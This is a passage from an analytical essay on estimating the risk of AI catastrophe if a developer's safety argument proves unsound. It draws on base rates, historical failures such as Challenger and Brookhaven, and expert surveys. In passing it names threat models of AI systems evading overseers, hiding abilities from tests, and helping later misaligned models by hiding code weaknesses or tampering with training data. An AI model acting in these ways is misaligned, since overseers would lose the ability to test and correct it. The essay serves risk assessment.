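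Averaging across all the classes gives about 3.75% with arithmetic means and 0.03% with geometric means. Freitas-Groff concluded that reasonable ways of combining the classes put the risk of extinction from AGI by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. A separate set of classes, which included governments and corporations, gave an estimate that AGI would control between 5% and 60% of the resources now available to people. An analyst whose definition of catastrophe includes losing control of the future would therefore need a different rate.

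### Objections and a later suggestion

A common objection is that this method turns into "reference class tennis", in which each side keeps choosing the class that supports its view. Freitas-Groff replied that some classes are still more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which comparison someone must rely on to reach a high or low estimate. In this case, the more weight someone gives to what humans did to other animals, the more worried they should be. This helps people understand a disagreement, but it doesn't settle how much weight the comparison deserves.

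One reader of the exercise suggested the other human species alive when *Homo sapiens* appeared as a closer comparison. Perhaps one species out of about 18, the Neanderthals, died out because of *Homo sapiens*, a rate of nearly 6%. But climate change may explain many of these extinctions, and some of the populations interbred with *Homo sapiens* instead of simply dying out, so the evidence is too weak to improve on the original species class.

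### Rates that ignore the failed argument

None of these rates can serve as a fallback estimate without adjustment, because none measures how often harm occurs when a safety argument has failed. The mammoth case involved no safety argument. The cars and drugs had all passed some kind of safety check, and many of those checks were right. The rate for threatening inventions covers every invention on the list, whether or not anyone had a good reason to think it safe.

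If some of the cases had sound safety arguments, the overall rate is too low for the cases that didn't. Suppose half of the threatening inventions had sound arguments and carried almost no risk. An overall rate of 3.94% would then imply a rate of about 7.9% for the other half. The same correction applies to a pre-argument estimate, and in both cases it requires the share of arguments that are sound.

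A more direct method is to collect safety arguments that people relied on and later found to be flawed, and then check what happened in each case.

### Brookhaven

Tegmark and Bostrom noticed a flaw in the safety report for Brookhaven's collider in 2005, but Kent (2000) had already described another in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*. One fear was that the collider might produce a strangelet, a hypothetical particle that could convert all the matter on earth into more of its own kind. Part of the report's cosmic-ray argument against this relied on the moon's survival. The collider would smash gold nuclei together, but the reassuring figures for the moon assumed that collisions involving iron were just as likely to produce strangelets. If only collisions between very heavy nuclei could produce them, the moon's survival set no limit on the risk.

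Kent also noted that the physicists who wrote the report had already revised it in response to criticism. They now accepted that strangelets with certain properties would invalidate all the evidence from astronomy, and relied instead on theoretical reasons to think that dangerous strangelets don't exist. Kent did not dispute those reasons, so they were surviving evidence in the sense used earlier.

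Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, then repaired the argument from the earth's survival. For most of the feared disasters, they could use the survival of other planets and very old stars, whose destruction would not have stopped anyone from observing it. This did not work for vacuum decay, in which a bubble of altered space would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path, because nobody could see it coming. They used the earth's relatively late formation instead. They concluded that natural catastrophes of these kinds happen at most about once in a billion years per planet and that the risk from accelerators is at least a thousand times smaller, which gave their limit of 10⁻¹² per year. An earlier calculation for strangelets, which Ord and colleagues describe as a key part of the safety report, had put the limit at 2 × 10⁻⁹.

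Kent disputed this repair in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, replying that it contained "a fundamental error". If planets face a constant risk of destruction after they form, a planet that formed late is as likely as an early one to last until observers evolve, so the date of the earth's formation is not evidence about the risk. The inference works only if the catastrophe would also have prevented planets from forming, which Kent considered implausible for most of the disasters in question. It is more plausible for vacuum decay, the case for which Tegmark and Bostrom most needed the inference. Kent added that, on conservative assumptions, accelerators might be only ten times less dangerous than nature, not a thousand times.

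No disaster followed in the five years that the collider ran before Tegmark and Bostrom's correction.

### Castle Bravo

The Castle Bravo bomb yielded 15 megatons, about two to four times what its designers had predicted, because they overlooked the lithium-7 reaction. Sources disagree about the predicted yield. Ord and colleagues give 4–8 megatons, Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives 6–7, and Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives 5–6.

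Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and reached islanders, servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. The prediction was off by a smaller factor than the Shuttle managers' estimate, but in the dangerous direction, and the people nearby had little protection against the error.

### The Space Shuttle

Before Challenger's last flight, NASA knew that hot gas had eroded the rubber seals (O-rings) in the boosters on earlier Shuttle flights. Officials argued that the flight was safe because the erosion on one earlier flight had reached only a third of the depth at which a ring had failed in a test. They called this "a safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the rings were not supposed to erode at all. If a crack runs a third of the way through a beam in a new bridge, he wrote, the bridge has no safety factor, because the design has already failed. NASA had treated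 a warning as evidence of safety because the earlier flights had ended well.

Estimates for individual parts of the Shuttle differed in the same way as those for the whole vehicle. NASA's management put the chance of a main engine failure at 1 in 100,000, the manufacturer's engineers at 1 in 10,000, and engineers at NASA's Marshall center at 1 in 300. Anyone who discarded management's figure could have used the engineers' estimates or the rocket record instead, and either would have been much closer to the truth.

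NASA later recalculated the risk of the early shuttle flights using what it had learned from 30 years of flying. According to collectSPACE, a space news site, the study put the chance of disaster at 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16, the last of which was Challenger's. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, found that the risk barely improved during those 25 flights because nobody had dealt with its main causes. It fell substantially only after accidents had revealed those causes. If these figures are right, NASA had only about a 7% chance of completing the first 24 flights without a loss, so either it was lucky or the new estimates are somewhat too high. Even at a risk of 1 in 10, several flights in a row would often pass without an accident, so a short clean record could not have supported an estimate of 1 in 100,000.

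### How much three cases can show

A rate calculated from these cases would depend mostly on definitions. None of them led to a global catastrophe. The Jeffreys formula turns zero out of three into 12.5%, most of which comes from the formula's starting assumption. If we instead count cases in which somebody died, the total is two out of three and the formula gives 62.5%. The number of cases is also debatable, because the Shuttle could count as one program that ended in disaster or as 135 flights, two of which did.

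The cases are also famous, and most famous failures involve a disaster. People rarely have a reason to look for a flaw in an argument when nothing goes wrong, so the reference class probably omits many harmless failures. It therefore tends to overstate how often flawed arguments lead to harm. For human extinction, the survivorship problem has the opposite effect and leads to an underestimate.

A flawed safety argument doesn't always mean the system is dangerous, as Brookhaven shows, but the true risk can also be far from the argument's estimate, as it was for the Shuttle. In both cases, evidence that didn't depend on the flawed argument was a better guide to the risk than the argument's failure.

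### Less selective classes

An analyst can reduce the selection problem by starting from a whole group of systems, including those that worked. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, compared the early risk of several technologies with the risk from causes that were already known and understood. The ratio of total risk to known risk was:

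- about 10 for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, which engineers developed under extreme time pressure;
- about 5 for the Shuttle just before Challenger's last flight;
- about 3 for the American Atlas rocket;
- about 1 for the Delta rocket, whose designers had replaced the unreliable parts of an earlier rocket, Thor;
- between 4 and 10 for nuclear reactors.

The reactor figure comes from comparing a 1975 study's prediction of one core melt per 20,000 years of reactor operation with the actual record of three in about 15,000 years. Two of the three, at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, involved causes that the study had not modeled.

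Benjamin and colleagues recommend multiplying a new system's calculated risk by about 2 if it uses familiar technology and its developers are under little time pressure. They recommend multiplying by about 5 if the technology is new and its developers are under significant pressure and treat cost or schedule as at least as important as safety, and by up to 10 in extreme cases. They recommend no adjustment once a system has completed 125 flights or other cycles of operation and its risk has leveled off. Most of their data come from spaceflight.

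AI development involves new technology and intense competition, so a factor of 5 or 10 seems more appropriate than a factor of 2. An argued risk of 0.1% would then become 0.5% or 1%. But the method assumes that the original figure came from a competent calculation that left something out. Multiplying the Shuttle managers' estimate by ten would still have left it about 150 times too low. The method also requires a number, so it can't be applied to a rating such as "very low".

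Drug approvals are another possible reference class, because regulators approve a drug only after reviewing a case for its safety and effectiveness. Freitas-Groff's product defects include a study of new drugs that US regulators approved between 2001 and 2010. About 32% of the drugs later had a safety problem, and 1.35% left the market because of one. If a later safety problem counts as a flaw in the original case, about 1 in 24 flawed cases ended in withdrawal.

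This class has a clear advantage over the three famous cases because its members qualified by their date of approval, before anyone knew how they would turn out. It also gives a rate conditional on a flaw, as a fallback should be. But the rate is too remote from AI catastrophe to use directly, because withdrawing a drug is very different from a catastrophe and doctors can usually notice a harmful drug before it has affected everyone who might take it. A similar study of safety cases for AI systems, or for other technologies that can fail suddenly and on a large scale, would be more useful.

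### Choosing a class before seeing its rate

The highest arithmetic mean in Freitas-Groff's table is more than 1,000 times the lowest, so the choice of reference class can affect the estimate more than anything the analyst does afterwards. The best way to choose a class is by how the harm would come about. A shared label, such as "new technology" or "software product", is much weaker evidence that two cases carry similar risks.

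If the failed argument claimed that a model could not help anyone build a biological weapon, the harm would come from people using a new tool. The closest cases are then past biological attacks and earlier technologies that made weapons easier to obtain. If the argument claimed instead that a model would not evade its overseers, the harm would come from something that can respond to attempts to stop it. Human adversaries can do this, and rival species can to some degree, so they are closer comparisons than asteroids or faulty car parts.

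Past cases of flawed safety arguments resemble the present case in how the argument failed, but often not in how the harm would happen. An AI system might conceal its flaws, for example, which an eroding O-ring can't do. Where no class of cases matches on both, the analyst can take the rate from the class where harm happens in the most similar way, then raise it to allow for the failed argument, as in the example with threatening inventions.

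The analyst should write down the reference class, the outcome and the period before looking up any rates. Otherwise the analyst can easily find reasons to prefer whichever class gives the expected answer. If a better class turns up later, the analyst can report both rates and explain the change. Freitas-Groff published a spreadsheet in which readers can change the weights. This makes the judgments easy to inspect, but it also lets readers adjust the weights until the total looks right.

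Recording the choice of reference class in advance prevents an analyst from adjusting it to fit the result, but two analysts may still choose different classes. Someone who expects advanced AI to pursue its own goals will find the comparison with a new species reasonable, while someone who expects it to remain an ordinary tool will prefer to compare it with earlier inventions. Others, including the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, deny that AI catastrophe has any usable reference class. Analysts who can't agree on a class can still publish the rate for each one they considered, along with the mechanism they had in mind, before anyone pools the rates into a single figure.

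## Using surveys of experts and forecasters

Instead of looking for comparable past cases, an analyst can ask informed people for a probability. The newest large set of answers comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public that the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed regularly since 2025. In the panel's ninth wave, between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the institute asked how likely an AI catastrophe would be if AI progressed slowly or rapidly up to 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers:

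| AI progress | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The event is a catastrophe, in the usual sense, caused directly by AI. Under slow progress, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, while under rapid progress it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The institute says the risk differs roughly fivefold between the two scenarios, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the difference by 2030 is more than twelvefold.

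These medians are for experts only, but the institute did publish superforecasters' answers about a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median superforecaster put the probability at 70%, the median expert at 62% and the median member of the public at 35%. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives an idea of the panel's size, with answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

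### Slow or rapid progress

An analyst choosing a fallback in late 2026 should give most of the weight to the rapid row. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. That is well beyond what the slow scenario describes. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) cite METR's estimate that Anthropic is now making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. The rapid scenario is still uncertain because it describes the world of 2030 and includes physical work, for which a mathematical proof is little evidence.

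The panel has also tended to underestimate AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the eighth wave, in which the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with 80% success. METR reported a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes on May 8, before the survey had closed. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert had earlier given a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. The Riemann hypothesis is one of them, and its proof came about 14 years before that deadline. One early success doesn't refute a 60% forecast, but like the software result, it suggests that the panel expected too little.

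If the analyst gives rapid progress a 75% probability and slow progress 25%, the risk by 2100 is roughly 8% (0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 2%). With even odds it is 6%. These figures are only a rough guide, because the calculation treats medians as if they were one person's probabilities and leaves out intermediate rates of progress. But within this range, the choice of weights matters less than many of the other choices described below.

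The weights can't be taken from the panel itself, because its members predicted a vote share rather than a probability. The question asked what share of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that the rapid scenario best matched reality. In 2025, the institute's first report wrongly stated that the average expert gave a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. The institute corrected the wording after critics pointed out the error.

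The two quantities can be very different. One expert might be certain that progress will be moderate, but expect 23% of colleagues to see it as rapid. Another might think there is a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone votes for "rapid", and otherwise expect no such votes. Both could answer 23%, although the first gives rapid progress no chance. An analyst who used 23% as the weight for rapid progress, and treated everything else as slow, would put the risk by 2100 at 3.8%, about half the figure above. In the eighth wave, the institute asked a clearer question about artificial general intelligence by requesting the *probability* that more than half of the panel would agree it existed before 2100. The median expert's answer was 80%.

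### Other recent surveys

Surveys of "catastrophic" AI risk often concern different events. In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of people who work on preventing human extinction and similar disasters, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The median answer among the 59 who allowed publication was 25%. The question did not mention AI, so extinction caused by nuclear war would count. So would permanent disempowerment in which nobody died, but not a disaster that killed 15% of people and left the rest to recover.

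Respondents also understood the question differently, so an average of their answers is not the probability of any single event. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it, even without humans as they exist today.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 types of AI risk. For 18 of them, they judged a catastrophic outcome within five years to be more than 10% likely if developers and governments carried on as usual. The threshold for "catastrophic" was a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or intangible harm on the scale of a civilization. The threshold for deaths alone is about 800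 times lower than the toll of a catastrophe that kills 10% of people, which would be about 800 million deaths.

| Respondents | Event | Period | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | By 2100 | 2% (slow progress), 10% (rapid) |
| LEAP experts | AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | By the end of 2050 | 62% |
| Delphi experts | One type of AI risk causes a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable intangible harm | Five years | More than 10% for 18 of 24 types |
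| Summit attendees | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | Before 2100 | 25% |

The Delphi results are hard to reconcile with the LEAP panel's. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of occurring, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. The LEAP experts put the chance of their smaller event by 2031 at no more than 25%. The 18 risks probably overlap a great deal, since one cyberattack could count under several headings, and the Delphi definition is broader because it includes "intangible harm". An analyst can't add or multiply the Delphi figures to get a total.

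Some surveys are evidence of serious concern but contain no probability that could be used as a fallback. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) found that most of the national security professionals it surveyed saw the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe as at or above what they would tolerate in pursuing global AI leadership. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% and tolerates almost none would be in that majority, as would someone who puts it at 20% and tolerates 15%. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports another such survey, in which more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.

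### The 2022 tournament

The gap between experts and superforecasters became widely known through the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants made forecasts, explained them in writing and tried to persuade one another in teams, with prizes for accuracy and for good explanations. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians for 2100:

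| Group | Catastrophe (more than 10% of people die within five years) | Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 12% | 3% |

Several months of argument hardly narrowed the gap. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. One participant doubted that written comment threads suited such complex topics. Another said feedback usually took more than a week to arrive, by which time they had forgotten the details of their own forecast.

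These figures date from 2022. The superforecasters' 2.13% is close to the expert panel's 2% for slow progress in 2026, but that may be a coincidence because the two groups answered different questions. Anyone still using 2.13% as a fallback is relying on a forecast made before most of the capabilities that now worry developers existed.

### The check on short-range accuracy

The Forecasting Research Institute later scored the tournament's participants on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall, and both did much better than educated members of the public. Both groups underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over the following 18 months and found that superforecasters had underestimated AI progress most, while AI experts had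 come closer but still underestimated it.

A forecast of catastrophe depends on how capable AI will become and how dangerous it would be at that level. The accuracy check covers only forecasts of capability. After the tournament, the institute asked participants for the probability of human extinction by 2100 *if* artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070. Under that condition, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. (The unconditional figures differ slightly from those in the table because fewer people answered.) Correcting for forecasts that underestimate AI progress could therefore raise these estimates several times over. The two groups would still disagree, since the superforecasters' conditional estimate of 1% is half the experts' unconditional estimate of 2%.

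The participants who were most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-range questions, so scoring those predictions also does not show which group is right about the danger.

The tournament's scores are weak grounds for relying only on its top forecasters. Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100, so the tournament used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting what others will answer. The experts who scored in the top fifth gave a median of 3% for catastrophe by 2100, compared with 12% for all AI experts, but there were only five of them. Superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' answers. Hadshar and the institute note that this may simply reflect a small social group whose members have talked to one another a lot.

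### Who answers

People who take part in a survey about the end of the world may not be typical of their profession. In the tournament, 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members see AI as a leading threat to humanity. The experts also dropped out more often (51%, compared with 19% of the superforecasters), and nobody knows how the experts who left would have answered at the end.

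Experts' professions seem to matter less. In LEAP's first three waves, the institute compared the answers of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers on each question. Only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, not many more than the roughly 20 expected by chance. However, the questions were about AI progress rather than catastrophe.

A survey with a low response rate can be badly biased even if many people reply. A large survey of AI researchers in 2022 had a response rate of about 17%. If half of the respondents put the risk above some level, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from about 8.5%, if none of the nonrespondents would have done the same, to about 91.5%, if all of them would have. Neither extreme is likely, but surveying more researchers at the same response rate would not narrow the range. Organizers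 can narrow it by following up with a random sample of nonrespondents and comparing their answers with those of the original respondents.

### Percentages and odds

The largest measured effect of wording comes from the tournament's survey of the public. When the institute asked for the chance of human extinction as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", the median was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Percentages may lead people to think of numbers between 1 and 99, while odds may remind them of lotteries.

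The institute tested this on the public, not on experts. One of its employees expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but even a hundredth of the effect would be a factor of 7,500, which is much larger than the difference between experts and superforecasters. An organizer can easily check for the effect by randomly assigning respondents to one of the two formats. If the answers differ greatly between formats, the respondents probably don't have a definite probability in mind.

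### Medians and means

Most surveys report the median because a few careless answers can't move it much. For the same reason, the median doesn't reflect how worried the most worried respondents are. If 60 of 100 respondents answer 1%, 30 answer 5% and 10 answer 60%, the median is 1% and the mean is 8.1%. If those ten answered 6% instead, the mean would fall to 2.7% but the median would stay at 1%.

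The summit survey shows this effect, with a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. Nine of the 59 respondents gave 70% or more, and their answers alone contributed at least 10.7 points of the mean. In the 2022 tournament, about one in 20 of the experts and superforecasters who gave a figure above zero put the risk of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 37% or more. Those answers alone would be enough to put that group's mean above 1.8%, nearly five times the superforecasters' median.

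The mean is the better starting point for a fallback if each respondent is equally likely to have the right view of the danger, for the same reason that an arithmetic mean suits competing base rates. The median is better if the high answers come from people who misread the question. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* found that disagreement between experts accounted for only about half of the total variation in their forecasts. The rest came from each expert's own uncertainty, which a single answer per person doesn't record. It is safest to publish every answer with the respondent's explanation, so that an analyst can see whether the high answers rest on arguments or on misunderstandings.

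### Why a survey figure is not the fallback

Survey respondents normally estimate the total probability of catastrophe, P(X), rather than the fallback, P(X|¬A). Scope is the first difference to address, because their estimates usually cover all AI systems over many decades.

For a safety argument about one system for one year, the analyst has to convert the panel's 10% risk by 2100 into a yearly risk and then estimate the system's share. The experts' answers for rapid progress imply a risk of about 0.22% a year until the end of 2030, 0.21% from then until 2050, and 0.11% for the rest of the century. For a decision about 2027, the right figure to start from is 0.22%, rather than the roughly 0.14% a year that comes from spreading the 10% evenly over the remaining 74 years or so. If the analyst thinks the system accounts for a tenth of the danger from all AI, its share is about 0.02%. That tenth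 is an invented number and could be much too low for the most capable system in the world.

The analyst then has to allow for what the respondents already believed about the failed argument. Experts on AI read developers' risk reports, and some of them may have given a low answer precisely because they found the reports convincing. Falling back on their answer would bring the discarded argument back into the estimate. Suppose the respondents thought the argument 90% likely to be sound and would have put the system's risk for the year at 0.005% if it was. The formula for correcting a pre-argument estimate then gives:

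P(X|¬A) = (0.02% − 0.9 × 0.005%) / 0.1 ≈ 0.16%

This is about eight times the uncorrected figure. In practice the analyst seldom knows the two extra numbers, because surveys rarely ask for them.

An analyst who uses an expert survey can also count favorable evidence twice. METR's reviews of Claude Opus 4.6 were public before the ninth wave, and some members of the panel had probably read them. An analyst who starts from the panel's figure and then lowers it because of those reviews may be using the same evidence again. Many forecasters also start from base rates, so averaging a survey with a base rate is useful only to the extent that the respondents hadn't already considered that rate.

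Nor do many respondents amount to many independent opinions when they have read the same material. If any two respondents' errors have a correlation of ρ, then *n* respondents carry as much information as this number of independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 272 respondents and a correlation of only 0.2 between them, the effective number of independent respondents is about five. Adding more respondents hardly helps, because this number can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, and that limit is five here. Agreement among hundreds of experts is therefore weak evidence if it traces back to a single report.

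For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), researchers asked 241 models from 33 developers a question about human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment that an earlier survey had put to 1,321 AI researchers. The models learned from human writing, including writing about AI risk, so an analyst who already has a human survey shouldn't treat the models' 10% estimate as a separate source.

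### A question that asks for the fallback

An analyst with time to commission a survey can avoid most of these corrections by asking for P(X|¬A) directly. The question needs to name the system, event and period, explain what it means for the argument to fail, and make clear which other evidence still counts. For a developer's argument that its system has less than a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in 2027, it might read:

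> The attached document argues that System S has less than a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe that begins in 2027. A catastrophe is an event in which more than 10% of the people alive at its start die within five years. Suppose you learn that a premise of this argument is false or that its conclusion does not follow, but you do not learn which step failed. The conclusion may still be true, and you should continue to use any evidence that does not depend on the argument. What is the probability that System S causes a catastrophe that begins in 2027? You may give any number, as a percentage or as "1 in N".

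Because the question says "you do not learn which step failed", respondents have to average over the ways the argument could fail. If the flaw is known, the survey should describe it instead, for example as "the model can hide its abilities from tests". Respondents can also treat the failure itself as evidence of higher risk, as they should if sound arguments are easier to make for safe systems. They can write in any number, which avoids the problem with Anthropic's 16-person staff survey, where the lowest option covered everything below 50%.

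Respondents should answer three more questions: how likely the argument is to be unsound, how high the risk is if it is sound, and how high the risk is overall. The total-probability formula links these answers to the fallback. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance of a flaw, a fallback of 5%, and a risk of 0.1% if the argument is sound. Their overall risk should then be 0.59%. If they answered 0.2%, at least one of their four numbers is wrong, and the organizer can ask them to reconsider before recording the answers. It would also help to ask for the overall risk before respondents read the document, and to record who had already read it.

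The question is hard to answer carefully because respondents have to imagine that an argument they may find convincing is wrong, then work out which of their other beliefs depended on it. Many will probably adjust their estimates too little. Asking them to list the evidence that would remain before they give a number should reduce this error, as should first asking about two or three specific flaws in the argument.

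AI forecasting systems make it easy to try many versions of the question. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that these systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, but lists conditional forecasts first among the remaining challenges. A fallback is a conditional forecast about an event with no precedent, so the systems' record on traditional questions only modestly supports their fallback estimates.

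Survey organizers cannot soon check forecasts of catastrophe against outcomes, so they may not notice if respondents are too fearful or too confident. They can add a question about a smaller event, such as "If an independent review finds the argument unsound, will the developer disclose within a year that the system gained unauthorized access to someone else's computers?" If a review does find a flaw, organizers can score the answers twelve months later. Good scores would show that respondents understand how the system behaves when an argument fails, but they would still be weak evidence about an event that kills 10% of people.

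## Calculating the lowest risk each fallback implies

Suppose a developer argues that its new model has a one-in-ten-million chance of causing a catastrophe in 2027. A regulator will tolerate a risk of one in a million, so the model passes if the argument is sound. A reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that the argument is unsound. The risk floor, meaning the lowest the overall risk could be, is that 10% multiplied by the reviewer's fallback estimate of the risk if the argument is unsound. A higher fallback estimate therefore gives a higher floor.

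| Fallback | Floor if P(¬A) = 1% | Floor if P(¬A) = 10% | Floor if P(¬A) = 100% (the fallback itself) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rates, geometric mean (extinction only) | 0.0003% | 0.003% | 0.03% |
| Expert median, slow AI progress | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% |
| Jeffreys formula, no catastrophes in 10 cases | 0.045% | 0.45% | 4.5% |
| Expert median, rapid AI progress | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| Corrected pre-argument estimate | 0.12% | 1.24% | 12.4% |
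| Principle of indifference | 0.5% | 5% | 50% |
| Worst case | 1% | 10% | 100% |

Of these fallbacks, only Freitas-Groff's base rates and the two expert medians rest on real data or real respondents. The Jeffreys row uses an invented record of ten cases, and the 12.4% comes from an invented analyst who started at 5%. The last two rows follow from formal rules. The values of P(¬A) are also illustrative. Freitas-Groff's figure covers only extinction, so it is a lower bound on the rate of catastrophe that those reference classes imply.

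With a 10% chance that the argument is unsound, the floor ranges from 0.003% to 10% depending on the fallback, a factor of about 3,300. This factor is the same in every column because changing P(¬A) multiplies every row equally. If a reviewer can't decide between a 1% and a 10% chance of a flaw, the floor is uncertain by a factor of ten, which is small compared with the uncertainty from the fallback.

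The floor can be at most 10%, the value in the worst-case row. A reviewer with a milder fallback has a lower floor.

In this example the floor is nearly the whole risk, because the argued figure adds less than one in ten million. A less ambitious argument could add much more. If the developer had claimed a risk of 0.1%, the argued figure would contribute 0.09 percentage points to every total in the middle column, and the totals would run from 0.093% to 10.09%, a factor of about 110. In the top row, doubting the argument would slightly lower the estimate, because the 0.03% fallback is below the claimed 0.1%.

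### Converting to one model and one year

The expert medians cover all AI systems until 2100, but the developer's argument covers one model for one year. A fair comparison requires both to cover the same event, period and systems.

Some published figures cover catastrophes from every cause. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel put this all-causes risk at 15% by 2100 under rapid AI progress. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI under rapid progress and about 30% under slow progress. Two-thirds of 15% is 10%, which matches the panel's direct estimate of the risk from AI. An analyst who has only an all-causes figure could make the same conversion, but the right share is uncertain. Some panelists found it hard to imagine a catastrophe without AI because they thought AI was becoming so involved in every route to one, while others thought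 the dangers unrelated to AI were substantial.

To convert a probability p over n years into a constant yearly risk, the formula is:

yearly risk = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/n)

The formula converts a 10% risk over the 74 years or so until 2100 to about 0.14% a year. Dividing 10% by 74 gives nearly the same answer, but division gives too low a figure for larger probabilities. A 50% risk over the same period is 0.93% a year by the formula and only 0.68% by division.

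The yearly risk can change as AI systems become more capable and as safeguards and laws change. Even under slow progress, the panel's answers imply about 0.02% a year until the end of 2030, 0.05% a year until 2050, and 0.02% a year for the rest of the century. Under rapid progress, the risk is highest at the start, at about 0.22% a year. Panelists wrote that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. Some also expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before anything killed a tenth of the world's people, which would make the later decades safer.

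Paul Christiano, who co-wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety, also sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (quoted in Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Losing control of AI is not the same as mass death, but anyone who shares his view should expect the average for the century to understate the risk in 2027.

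The last conversion assigns part of the risk to one developer. If five developers had equally dangerous systems, each would account for 20% of the danger. If the leader's systems were as dangerous as the other four developers' combined, the leader would account for half. A developer's share of users is a poor substitute for its share of danger. Measured by users, Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 would count for nothing, though Axios reported that the company uses it "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data.

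A regulator deciding whether to block a model needs a different share, the share of total risk that blocking it would remove. If a rival is about to release something similar, blocking the model may remove little of the risk, even though the model would account for a large share if released.

A model can also contribute to harm after the developer replaces it. In two of the routes to harm in Anthropic's August report, a model helps later, misaligned models by hiding weaknesses in code or tampering with their training data. The period should therefore run until the harm could occur, even if the model is in use for only a few months.

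Suppose the new model accounts for a tenth of the danger from all AI in 2027, a share invented for this example. The base rate covers about fifty years, so its yearly figure is 0.0006%. The expert figures use the yearly risks for the period through 2030.

| Fallback | Before conversion | One model in 2027 | Floor if P(¬A) = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rates, geometric mean (extinction only) | 0.03% | 0.00006% | 1 in 17 million |
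| Expert median, slow AI progress | 2% | 0.0018% | 1 in 560,000 |
| Expert median, rapid AI progress | 10% | 0.022% | 1 in 45,000 |
| Worst case | 100% | 100% | 1 in 10 |

Conversion widens the range of estimates from a factor of 3,300 to about 1.7 million. Estimates from surveys and base rates shrink when an analyst narrows the question, but the worst case stays at 100% and the principle of indifference at 50%, whether the period is a month or a century. The 12.4% estimate already concerned a single system, so it does not need to be reduced to one model's share. The conversion of the 4.5% Jeffreys figure depends on what the ten cases were. If each was a year of the whole industry, the figure is already a yearly risk, and the model's share is 0.45%. If each was an individual model, the 4.5% already applies to one model.

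### Hubinger's estimate and the "low" rating

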